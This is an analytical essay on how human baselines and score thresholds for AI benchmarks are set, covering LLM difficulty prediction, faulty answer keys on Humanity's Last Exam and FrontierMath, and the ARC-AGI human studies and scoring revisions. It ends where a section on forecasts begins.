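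They also had 13 models answer the questions, and combined the strongest signals with simple features such as question length. The best rank correlations with real difficulty were 0.45 for the doctors' exam and 0.49 for the physician assistants'. Simple ratings by Claude Opus 5 did about as well. Benton found similar correlations for human experts, although the exams and the type of correlation were different.

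For the physician assistants' exam, the typical prediction error was about 1 unit on the Rasch scale. With an error of that size, if a candidate really has a 50% chance on an item, the predicted chance would be 27% or 73%. The simple features alone gave an error of 1.16 units, so the models improved the predictions only modestly. Xiong and colleagues also fitted the prediction to 370 questions whose human difficulty they knew, which a developer with no human results could not do.

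Kassab and colleagues tried the full Angoff method with five language models, and the result looks better. The models' average cut score was 68.9%, against 69.1% for the lecturers, and their estimates correlated more strongly with the students' actual success rates (0.55, against 0.44 for the lecturers). The models also agreed more closely than the lecturers did, with cut scores between 66% and 72%. But models with similar training data may agree because they share mistakes. Both panels had also seen the students' past grades, which probably brought their estimates closer together, and a new benchmark has no such record. Each model made only one set of estimates, and the paper names some of the models inconsistently.

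Without such information, language models tend to underestimate how hard questions are for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found this for GPT 5.4 on a reading and writing test, where the older GPT-4.1 gave the most accurate predictions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models underestimated difficulty on a Brazilian national exam of 1,031 items. Li and colleagues found the same tendency in the more advanced models they tested, and GPT-5's difficulty estimates matched students' results less well on average than GPT-4.1's. A human baseline calculated from such estimates would be too high, and using a more capable model won't necessarily fix the error.

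Having models pretend to be weaker test-takers doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues instructed models to answer as students with limited knowledge of the subject, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, still far above what a struggling student would score. Simulated answers can also vary too little. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) gave questionnaires to language models playing different people, and on most items the answers varied less than the Rasch model predicts for real respondents.

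### What predicted difficulty adds to a small human study

If people can take a random selection of the benchmark's items, their average is a fair estimate without any of this machinery. Difficulty predictions from experts or models can still make the estimate more precise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the items' success rates, *k* is the number of items people take, and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual success rates, the standard error from items falls from *s*/√*k* to roughly

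*s* × √(1 − *r*²) / √*k*.

With 50 items and a standard deviation of 23 points, the error is 3.3 points without predictions and 2.8 points with predictions that have a correlation of 0.5, about the highest in these studies. The developer could achieve the same improvement by testing people on 17 more items. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the error to 1.4 points, but none of the judges or models here came close.

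Linking is harder to avoid when some items are private. If people can take only the public items but models can take both sets, the models' results are the main evidence of whether the private set is harder. The human estimate for the private set depends almost entirely on the assumption that the same items are hard for people and models. A developer could test this assumption by giving people a small random sample of the private items under supervision and then retiring those items.

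## Finding the highest score a benchmark allows

The methods so far estimate what people would score, but they don't show whether anyone can reach a given threshold. If the answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 items, someone who answers every question correctly will score about 80% and miss a 90% threshold.

Wrong keys also turn up in ordinary exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used questions from student exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam, so a student who got all 25 right would have scored 92%. The check found no errors in two other exams. This method takes little work, but it can undercount errors because it misses any wrong key that two or more models happen to match.

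### The attainable ceiling

The attainable ceiling is the score a perfect solver would get, given the faults in the key. Let *e* be the share of items with a faulty key, and *m* the chance that a perfect solver's answer matches the key on one of them. The solver gets all the sound items and matches some of the faulty ones by luck:

ceiling = (1 − *e*) + *e* × *m* = 1 − *e*(1 − *m*).

A 90% threshold is therefore reachable only if *e*(1 − *m*) is 10% or less.

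The value of *m* depends on what is wrong with the item. If the key lists the wrong option on a multiple-choice question, a perfect solver never matches it, and *m* is 0. If two options are equally valid and the key accepts only one, *m* is 1/2. If none of the five options is right, the solver has to guess, and *m* is 1/5. On questions with free-form answers, *m* is usually close to 0, unless the fault is something like a typo that the solver can correct for.

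Suppose a 100-item test has six items with the wrong option in the key, four with two valid answers and two with no valid answer among five options. A perfect solver would average 88 + 0 + 2 + 0.4 = 90.4%. Grading mistakes can lower the highest possible score further. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, uses a language model to judge whether an answer matches the key. If the judge rejected 2% of correct answers, the highest possible score would fall by almost 2 points.

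Faulty answer keys do less damage when people and the system answer the same questions. If people can solve 60% of the questions, the system can solve 70%, and 15% of the keys are wrong, people will score 51% and the system 59.5%. The gap is smaller, but the system is still ahead. Faulty keys do more damage when the threshold comes from somewhere else, such as a round number or a similar exam with a cleaner key, because they lower only the system's score.

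### Correcting for guessing

Guessing raises scores at the other end of the scale. The usual correction assumes that test-takers know a share *K* of the answers and choose at random among *c* options on the rest. Their score is then *S* = *K* + (1 − *K*)/*c*, which gives

*K* = (*S* − 1/*c*) / (1 − 1/*c*).

The earlier estimate that MMLU's crowd workers knew about 13% of the answers comes from this formula. If a benchmark mixes question formats and has faulty keys, *g* can stand for the score from pure guessing and *C* for the ceiling, and the formula becomes

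*K* = (*S* − *g*) / (*C* − *g*).

On Humanity's Last Exam, 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so *g* is at most 0.24 × 1/5, or 4.8%. With a ceiling of 85%, a score of 50% means the system knows about 56% of the answers. Without the correction for guessing, the estimate would be 59%.

The correction works badly for very low scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.7% for GPT-4o and 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If every multiple-choice question had five options, both models scored lower than someone who guessed on those questions and left the rest blank would be expected to, and the formula gives a negative estimate of their knowledge. The models were not choosing at random, and the organisers had used these same models to decide which questions to keep.

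### How the exam's filter let wrong keys through

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, attracted partly by a $500,000 prize pool. They had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A free-form question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, expert review then reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

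This filter keeps questions that are too hard for the models, but it also keeps questions that the models answered correctly and the contributor got wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 16%. The real share is uncertain because contributors could try several versions of a question, but any filter of this kind will raise the share of wrong answer keys.

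The human review that followed was not designed to catch every error. Reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. Such a limit was probably unavoidable with 13,000 difficult questions. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and paid students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

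The filter also made the early scores low by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a large gap between the models and the "expert human frontier", but they report no score for any group of experts on the exam as a whole. A threshold of 50% or 90% therefore can't be compared with a measured human score.

### What the audits found

Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 300 questions before releasing the final dataset. They used the first to identify common faults and removed or revised similar questions. In the second, experts still disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of questions after the question writers had a chance to reply. With a sample of 300, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 19.5%.

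The disagreement was higher in biology, chemistry and health, at about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, an outside research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology answers against published literature using human and AI review, and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading.

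Phan and colleagues argue that a single reviewer can easily be mistaken. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions also rely on contributors' own experiments, whose results a literature search may not confirm. These are reasonable objections to the 29% estimate, but letting question writers defend their own answers may make the estimate too low.

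The dispute has little effect on the error rate for the whole exam. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the questions, so raising their error rate from 18% to 29% raises the overall rate only from 15.4% to about 17.4%.

The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected edition from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Experts checked the question, answer and explanation for all 2,500 items, with language models providing extra solutions. The team passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain.

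Less than 73% of the exam is wrong, because many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues also limited their repairs to five scientific fields and were cautious with subjects that lack firm standards of proof, so some of the uncertain items are probably fine.

If a model's gain on the full exam comes only from items with a changed question or answer, then dividing that gain by the model's gain on the changed items gives the share of items that were changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full text-only exam and 38.04 points on the changed items, which gives a share of 26%. Four of the other six models in the table also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

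Some of those items had a key that models could match. Models matched the official answer on 8% to 20% of the items before the revision and on 43% to 52% afterwards. Dividing each model's earlier score by its later one gives 17% to 40%, which suggests that *m* is roughly 0.3. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the models matched the old key only on items they could solve correctly.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about the expected acceptance rate when one language model drafts text and a second, identical model accepts or rejects each piece. The original answer was slightly below 1, because computer chips introduce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

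The models also did better on the repaired items than on the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them and, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the others. This may be partly because a question with a wrong key could pass the original filter without being difficult. But models also helped to propose the repairs, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. The difference was only about 1 point for Gemini 3 Pro, so the bias, if there is one, did not help every model equally.

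### What 50% and 90% mean on this exam

The table shows how well a system would have to do to reach two round-number thresholds. One end of each range assumes that a perfect solver never matches a faulty answer key, and the other assumes that it matches one 30% of the time. The figures do not account for guessing.

| Share of faulty items | Basis | Ceiling | True accuracy needed to score 50% | True accuracy needed to score 90% |
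|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Two thirds of the disputed answers are right after all | 95% to 97% | 52% to 53% | 93% to 95% |
| 15.4% | Phan and colleagues' audit | 85% to 89% | 56% to 59% | Out of reach |
| 26% | Items changed by Zhai and colleagues | 74% to 82% | 61% to 68% | Out of reach |
| 40% | The same, plus half of the uncertain items | 60% to 72% | 69% to 83% | Out of reach |

A threshold of 50% is reachable in every row, but its meaning differs considerably between the first row and the last. A threshold of 90% makes sense only if the audits greatly overstate the problem. The 40% row is a deliberately pessimistic case.

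In Zhai and colleagues' comparison from February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the original text-only questions, 40.4%, though stronger models have come out since. Dividing 40.4% by the ceilings in the 15.4% row gives a true accuracy of 45% to 48%, and the model scored 48.2% on the corrected edition. It was almost 10 points short of a 50% threshold on the original edition and less than 2 points short on the corrected one.

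### The FrontierMath correction

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Version 2 followed a month later and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A breakdown on the wiki systems-analysis.ru matches this percentage.

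| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

If no correct answer could match the answer key on a third of the problems, the highest possible score on the original version was about 67%. If that was true of all 42% of problems with errors, the maximum was 58%, but some of the errors were presumably minor. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, which is about 85% of a 67% maximum.

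Scores from before and after the correction can't be compared directly. A model that could solve 60% of the problems would score about 40% on the original version and 60% on version 2, assuming the original had a ceiling of 67% and the repaired problems are as hard as the rest. A chart combining the two scores would show a 20-point jump with no change in ability. To avoid this, Epoch calculated version 2 scores for some earlier models. Backlist reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, which makes sense if the faulty problems lowered all the models' scores about equally.

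A threshold is less robust than a ranking. An 80% target was probably impossible to reach on the original FrontierMath but may be reasonable on version 2.

### When a system scores above the ceiling

Suppose a system scores 93% on the original Humanity's Last Exam, where the 15.4% error estimate implies a ceiling of 85% to 89%. The estimate may have been too high, perhaps because reviewers disputed correct answers or because a capable solver can work out what a badly worded question meant. A lenient grader could also push the score above the ceiling.

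The other possibility is that the system learned the answer key. The 2,500 questions and their answers are public, and a model trained on them can reproduce the key's wrong answers along with the right ones.

The items with confirmed errors help to distinguish these explanations. If the audit overestimated the error rate, the system's answers should still differ from the key on most of these items. If the system memorised the key, it should match the key on these items about as often as on any others. With 60 such items and a 10% chance of matching each by luck, a system would match about six, give or take two or three. If it matched 30, it would most likely have memorised the key, although it could also have picked up the same misconception as the question's writer from sources they shared.

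In Zhai and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro matched the original answer key on 19% of the items they later changed, compared with about 48% of the others. A model that had memorised most of the key would not show such a gap.

The private questions provide another check, because a model can't have memorised answers it has never seen. If a system also scores 93% on them, and they have about as many errors as the public ones, the error estimate is probably too high. If it scores 70%, the public score is suspect. A score under 85% doesn't rule out memorisation, because a system can learn part of the answer key and stay below the ceiling.

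### An upper limit without a human baseline

The ceiling lets a developer reject some thresholds without testing anybody. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, a threshold above about 80% is hard to justify. The ceiling is 80.5% if we take the upper end of Phan and colleagues' interval, 19.5% disagreement, and assume a perfect solver never matches a faulty key. It is about 82% if we use Zhai and colleagues' changes and assume the solver matches a faulty key 30% of the time. A threshold a few points lower still is sensible, because near the ceiling a system's score depends heavily on which faulty keys it matches.

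This limit doesn't indicate how well people would do. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences make up 9%. A mathematician and a humanities scholar might each be able to solve 60% of the questions in their own area and guess on the multiple-choice questions elsewhere. With the same 85% ceiling for everyone, the mathematician would score about 24%, the scholar about 9%, and a team with specialists of the same standard in every subject about 53%. A 50% threshold would be just below the team's score but about twice the mathematician's.

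## Fixing the number: how the ARC-AGI targets were chosen and revised

A study or an estimate usually gives the developer a range for the human score, such as 50% to 70%. The attainable ceiling rules out the highest numbers, but someone still has to choose a threshold from those that remain. The middle of the range is the best choice only if a threshold that is too low does as much harm as one that is too high.

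### A rule for unequal costs

Let *T* be the threshold and *H* the true human score, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose the penalty for a wrong threshold is *a* for each point *T* is below *H* and *b* for each point it is above. For a "human-level" headline, *a* reflects the harm of announcing too early, and *b* the harm of denying the label to a system that deserves it.

Now raise *T* by a small step. If *H* is above *T*, the step brings the threshold closer to the truth and saves *a* per point. If *H* is below *T*, the step takes the threshold further away and costs *b* per point. If *F*(*T*) is the probability that *H* is below *T*, raising the threshold pays as long as

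*a* × (1 − *F*(*T*)) > *b* × *F*(*T*).

The left side shrinks and the right side grows as *T* rises, so the best threshold is where they are equal:

*F*(*T*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

This is the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the estimated human score. If setting the number a point too low is three times as bad as setting it a point too high, the developer should choose a number that has a 75% chance of exceeding the human score.

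Suppose, using invented figures, that the best estimate of the average individual score is 60%, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Cost of a point too low : cost of a point too high | Quantile | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 56.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 60.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 63.4% |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 66.4% |

If setting the threshold too low is three times as bad as setting it too high, a threshold of 63.4% has an expected loss about 20% lower than a threshold of 60%. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the same ratio would put the threshold at 66.7%. Better human data reduces the standard deviation, which moves the threshold towards the middle of the distribution.

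The quantile describes uncertainty about the average score, not the spread between people. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the person at the 75th percentile scores about 70%, above the 63.4% in the table. A developer who wants to require better-than-average performance should first choose a statistic that reflects it, such as the 75th percentile of people's scores, and then apply the rule to that statistic.

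The rule also assumes that every extra point of error does the same harm. That isn't true of a fixed loss, such as paying a large prize to the wrong winner. The estimates of harm are guesses too. But if a developer writes down "3 to 1", critics have a specific assumption to dispute, which they don't have if the developer gives only the 85% target.

### The 85% target for the first ARC-AGI

When ARC Prize chose its target in 2024, the organisers had two human results to go on: a crowd average of 83.8% on 40 of the easier training tasks, and the scores of two people who had tried the 100 private tasks used in the contest. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that these two people scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task.

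The testers' result is good evidence that the tasks were solvable and the answer key had few errors. It provides almost no information about the average person, because two people are too few and nothing suggests that they were typical. The foundation's technical paper on the next version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), attributes scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

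The 85% target was close to the first result and well below the second. In its correction the day after launch, ARC Prize credited a reader with spotting the false comparison to the human average and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered targets as high as 95% to 100%. They said they stayed with 85% because of the existing literature and because they wanted a score high enough to count as solving the benchmark but low enough to allow for its imperfections.

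The first reason is weak because the literature covered only the easier training set, so it pointed to a human average below 85% on the contest tasks. The second reason concerns the highest attainable score, which was probably much higher than 85%, since for every private task at least one of the two testers had given an answer that matched the key. Imperfections could justify a target of perhaps 95%.

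In June 2024, 85% was still barely defensible as an estimate of the human average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a well-informed person had estimated the average on the contest tasks at 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then 85% would be at the 84th percentile of that estimate, and the cost rule would give 85% as the threshold if announcing too early were about five times as bad as announcing too late.

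That defence held for about three months, until LeGris and colleagues published their average of 60.2% with two attempts on the public evaluation set in September 2024. If the estimate is 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, 85% is five standard deviations above it, and the rule gives 85% only if setting the target a point too low is over three million times as bad as setting it a point too high. The average on the private tasks may have been lower still, since according to *ARC-AGI-2* they have generally proved harder than the public ones.

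85% was still a reasonable prize target. Nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025, but the distant target doesn't seem to have put people off. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third version, reports that 1,430 teams entered in the first year and 1,455 in the second. The organisers were right to keep the number and withdraw the claim about human performance, but the association between the two persisted. *ARC-AGI-2* describes the scores of 76% and 88% that an OpenAI model reached in late 2024 as "surpassing the nominal human baseline", without giving a figure for that baseline.

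### The human study for ARC-AGI-2

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly to fix the lack of first-party human data. It uses the same kind of coloured grids, with harder rules. The organisers invited members of the public to a conference room in San Diego, up to 34 at a time, and gave each person a randomised set of candidate tasks. They paid each participant $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved.

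407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. Any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, and participants had to solve all of them to get full credit. A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people succeeded within two attempts, which is also the limit for AI systems.

The organisers published several human figures from this study, and they describe different things.

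| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 62% | Success rate over all attempts at test grids, including grids that did not make the final benchmark |
| 75% | Average share of people who solved each test grid in the final benchmark |
| 66% | Share of the tasks they attempted that the average participant solved |
| 60% | Average score on the semi-private set, which the organisers use to test commercial models |
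| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |

The 75% is higher than the 62% because the organisers had removed many of the tasks that people failed. Solving one test grid is also easier than solving a whole task, which helps explain why the 66% is lower than the 75%. The semi-private average is probably the lowest because the tasks that most people solved easily went into the public training set.

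The 60% and the 100% come from a table in the launch post by ARC Prize (2025). The table also lists a human average of 64.2% for the first ARC-AGI. The post states that all the scores allow two attempts, but 64.2% is the H-ARC average for three. With two attempts, the average is 60.2% for the first ARC-AGI and 60% for ARC-AGI-2, a gap of 0.2 points instead of the table's 4.2. The people, pay and procedures also differed, so the similar averages don't prove that the two versions are equally hard.

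An independent estimate of the semi-private average is lower, at about 53%. It is based on a histogram in the technical paper, which appears to show an average of about 4.8 solvers for each semi-private task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that about 9 to 10 people attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, and dividing by 10 gives 48%.

But the number of people may be wrong. The 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids average 7.3 per grid. Dividing the same attempts by the 1,417 tasks the post mentions gives 9.5, which suggests that "9 to 10" might count attempts at grids, not people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, gives a range of 2 to 10 people per task, and an average above 9 would require nearly every task to be close to the maximum. If about seven people tried each task, 4.8 solvers would mean an average of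 66%. The published 60% is in the middle of these estimates, so it is reasonable to use, give or take several points.

The organisers also made it possible to apply the human average from one set to another, which the first version did not allow. They divided the evaluation tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, with average human success rates within 1 percentage point of each other. The true averages could differ by more. If eight people tried each task, chance alone would give each set's average a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two sets a standard error of about 2. Applying an average across these sets is still far better than using one from an easier training set.

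The organisers kept the target of 85% after measuring an average score of 60% and a panel score of 100%. They had been using that target since before anyone had tested a crowd on the evaluation tasks. Reaching it was worth $700,000 in the 2025 contest. ARC Prize's March version of the 2026 rules guaranteed the top award whatever the score and offered a $200,000 bonus for passing 85%. By June, ARC Prize was awarding a $275,000 grand prize for the best write-up of a solution, graded on six criteria.

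### What a two-solver filter lets through

The requirement that two people solve each task sounds like a guarantee that people can do it. With about nine people per task, it is a fairly weak one. Suppose only one person in nine is able to solve a certain task. The chance that at least two of nine random people solve it is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ = 1 − 0.346 − 0.390 = 0.264.

So about 26 of every hundred such candidate tasks end up in the benchmark. These tasks will also look easier than they are, because the published figures exclude any task with zero or one solver.

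| True share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with nine people | Average success rate seen in the tasks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (one in nine) | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |
| 75% | Almost 100% | 75% |

The distortion is large for the hardest tasks and negligible for ordinary ones, so how much it inflates the average depends on how many candidate tasks were very hard. The filter also errs in the opposite direction by rejecting 30% of the tasks that a quarter of people can solve.

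A task's chance of passing also depends on the number of testers. If one in nine people can solve a task, the chance that at least two testers solve it is 18% with seven testers, 31% with ten and 47% with fourteen. A developer who keeps adding testers until a second person succeeds will eventually accept almost any solvable task.

Passing the filter doesn't show that a task has only one reasonable answer either. ARC Prize allows two attempts partly because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and partly to allow for unintended ambiguity. In an extreme case, a task has nine equally good answers, but only one is in the answer key. Someone who gives two different answers has a 22% chance of matching the key, and the chance that at least two of nine people match it is 63%. A perfect solver would also have a 22% chance, so the task would lower the score that even a perfect solver could expect.

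The written selection rule in *ARC-AGI-2* was slightly looser than the slogan, because it required only that two people each solve "one or more sub-pairs", meaning at least one of a task's test grids. A task with two grids could qualify if two people each solved a different grid, even if nobody solved both. The paper also describes a final check in which two independent testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets, which should have removed such cases.

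The inflated success rates have the same remedy as GPQA's: giving the finished set to people who had no part in choosing its tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3: "100% solvable" and a 42% success rate

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 small games, called environments, each with several levels. The organisers ran test sessions in San Francisco three times a week, which let the developers revise games between sessions. ARC Prize counts 458 participants, while the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts.

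At least two people again had to succeed, this time by completing every level of a game they had never seen. If fewer than two did, the developers watched the recordings to see where people got stuck, and revised the game. This is a sensible way to find a confusing mechanic. It also means that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" is a condition for inclusion in the benchmark.

The organisers published results for the 25 public environments, in which people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One game had 54 attempts because it had been part of an early preview, so it counts too heavily in that figure. If each game counts equally, the average success rate is 45%. In 10 of the 25 games, at least half of the players finished. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished the game labelled bp35, and 2 of 12 finished sp80.

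ARC Prize writes that five or more people typically beat each environment. That is true of 16 of the 25 public games, though often out of more than ten players.

45% is more likely to be too high than too low for an average person facing the whole benchmark. The public games are deliberately easier than the private ones. The organisers also excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and did not count a play of 30 actions or fewer as an attempt. Some of the people they left out would presumably have failed.

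Finishing a game is a stricter test than the official score, which gives credit for each completed level. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels. Five of the public games had exactly ten attempts, so the published list shows how far every player got. On those games, people finished 56% of the time. They would have scored 67% if every completed level earned full credit under the official weights, which favour later levels. Their real scores would be different because the official rule also deducts points for wasted actions.

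The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the technical paper gives no average human score. Working from the paper's charts with the help of an AI model, momom2 estimates that the average is between 40% and 80%. That range includes both 45% and 67%, but it is too wide for setting a threshold. A better estimate for the private games would require the human results on those games, which the organisers have collected but not published.

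### From the second-best player to the median player

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its efficiency score used the second-best of ten players as the human reference. According to The Decoder, this was meant to exclude a single exceptional performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists 14 April as the date the reference changed to the median player.

ARC Prize gave luck as the main reason. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well someone played afterwards. If the reference was close to the best run, one unlucky choice could decide the score for that level. The organisers also wanted the reference to reflect more typical play.

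Suppose five players complete a level in 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24 actions. The change moves the reference from 12 actions to 15. Because the score is the square of the ratio of the reference to the agent's actions, every score rises by a factor of (15/12)², or 1.56, up to the cap. An agent that needs 100 actions goes from 1.4% to 2.3%, and one that needs 15 goes from 64% to 100%.

The organisers put the net effect at about half a percentage point. That may have been accurate for the AI systems of the time, since the best model in the technical paper's launch table scored 0.50%, but the effect can be many times larger for scores near human level.

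The median covers only the people who completed the level, so it also depends on how many did. If that number is even, the rule uses the slower of the two middle finishers, according to ARC Prize's scoring documentation.

| Players who complete the level | Reference at launch | Reference since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2nd-best | 2nd-best |
| 4 or 5 | 2nd-best | 3rd-best |
| 10 | 2nd-best | 6th-best |

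The change makes no difference on a level that only two or three people complete. Three of the 13 people who tried the game su15 finished it, so the "median" player on its last level is the second-best of 13. On the easiest game, the median player is the sixth-best of ten. The standard is therefore strictest on the levels where people struggle most, which tend to be the late levels that count most towards the score.

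The organisers had no obvious alternative. A median over all players, with those who failed ranked as slower than everyone who finished, would have no value on the last levels of 15 of the 25 public games, because fewer than half of the players finished each of those games. Publishing the share of people who completed each level next to the reference would at least show readers which kind of median it is.

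The April update also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level doesn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. An agent can now score 100% without matching the median player's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means the agent has matched or beaten it on all of them. For example, in a game with five levels, an agent that earns 115% on the first four can use about 20% more actions than the reference on the fifth and still get 100% for the game.

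The technical paper's text limits the score on each level to 115%, but its formula squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which allows 132%. An agent that scored 132% on each of the first four levels could use 68% more actions than the reference on the last level and still score 100% overall. ARC Prize offers $700,000 for a score of exactly 100%, so the difference could decide who wins.

### Solvability or the average

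The organisers' case for using solvability as the standard starts from their definition of AGI. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and considers AGI achieved when nobody can find any more. By that definition, a system that matches the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2 could still be missing a whole type of reasoning that many people can do. The two-solver rule directly addresses whether people can solve the tasks the system fails, which is what matters under this definition.

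The average may also understate what people can do. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned $5 per solved task and had a 90-minute limit, so they could earn more by skipping difficult tasks. The median attempt at a test grid lasted 2.3 minutes, whereas the H-ARC workers spent almost 7 minutes on each evaluation task, although H-ARC also asked them for written explanations. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, some participants abandoned the harder games to try more of the easy ones. The organisers attributed this to a misreading of the payment scheme, but the participants may have understood it fairly well.

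The case for using the average human score is strongest when someone compares human and AI scores directly. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study attempted an average of 33 test grids each, so the human score of 100% is a pooled result from hundreds of people, while an AI score of 60% comes from one system. Pooling raises AI scores too. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the best entry in the first ARC contest in 2020 scored 20%, but all the entries together solved 49% of the tasks.

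momom2 calls the ARC-AGI-3 comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which normally means searching through analyses until one looks significant. The accusation goes too far, since the organisers disclosed their selection and scoring rules. But the comparison is misleading. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency that penalises slow play. An average person would not score 100% on that measure, and nobody has published what they would score.

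A threshold based on solvability also excludes most people, because very few individuals could solve everything that two people in ten can solve. It would be odd to make that a necessary condition for general intelligence. The organisers could coherently reply that AGI should match humanity as a whole rather than one person, but then "easy for humans" is the wrong description of a game that 2 out of 14 people finished.

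Each standard supports a different claim. A system that beats the average does as well as a typical participant, and one that approaches 100% can do almost everything in the benchmark that people can. On ARC-AGI-2, the first claim requires a threshold slightly above 60%, depending on the cost ratio, and the second requires one just below the attainable ceiling. The 85% target supports neither claim, although ARC Prize still invites readers of its *ARC-AGI-2* page to reach it.

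### Publishing and revising a threshold

Anyone who publishes a threshold should say in the same sentence whether it is a prize target, an estimate of a human score or a number chosen for convenience. If it is based on an estimate, they should report the estimate, its uncertainty and the assumed cost ratio alongside it, so that others can recalculate the threshold when better data arrives.

The pass condition also needs to be exact. The ARC-AGI-2 launch post offers the grand prize for a score "greater than 85%" in one place and to the first team that "reaches 85%" in another. Since 85% of 120 tasks is exactly 102, a team that solved 102 would win only under the second wording. Stating the condition as "at least 102 of 120 tasks" would avoid the dispute.

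The developer should report the average individual score and the panel score together, under the same attempts rule, with the number of people who tried each item. If the developer used human results to select the items, the average should come from people whose results were not used for selection. Publishing results for each item, as in the public ARC-AGI-3 table, lets readers calculate statistics the developer left out.

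It helps to decide in advance what would justify a revision, such as new human data, faulty items or mistakes in the scoring rule. A system getting close to the target is a bad reason, because a change at that point looks like an attempt to stop the system from passing, even when it improves the benchmark. The ARC-AGI-3 revision was well timed because it came within weeks of launch, when every listed model scored 0.50% or less and no claim of human-level performance depended on the result.

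After a revision, the developer should give the threshold a new version number, keep the old threshold visible, and recalculate earlier results where the records allow it. Recalculation is easy for ARC-AGI-3 because the action counts stay the same and only the human reference changes. Contests and forecasts that began under the old threshold should normally be settled under it, unless the original terms allowed for changes.

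Sometimes the description of the number has to change but the number can stay, as in June 2024. The correction then has to appear everywhere the old description did, including leaderboards, charts and later papers, because readers who see the number there are unlikely to have seen the post that withdrew the claim.

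## Reading forecasts that depend on a threshold

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the first "weakly general" AI system would arrive on 3 September 2027 and the first "general" one on 8 November 2030. Forecasters put half the probability before each date and half after. Strictly, both dates are forecasts of when somebody will announce a system that meets a list of conditions, including several score thresholds, though they are easy to misread as forecasts of human-level AI.

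### What the two questions require

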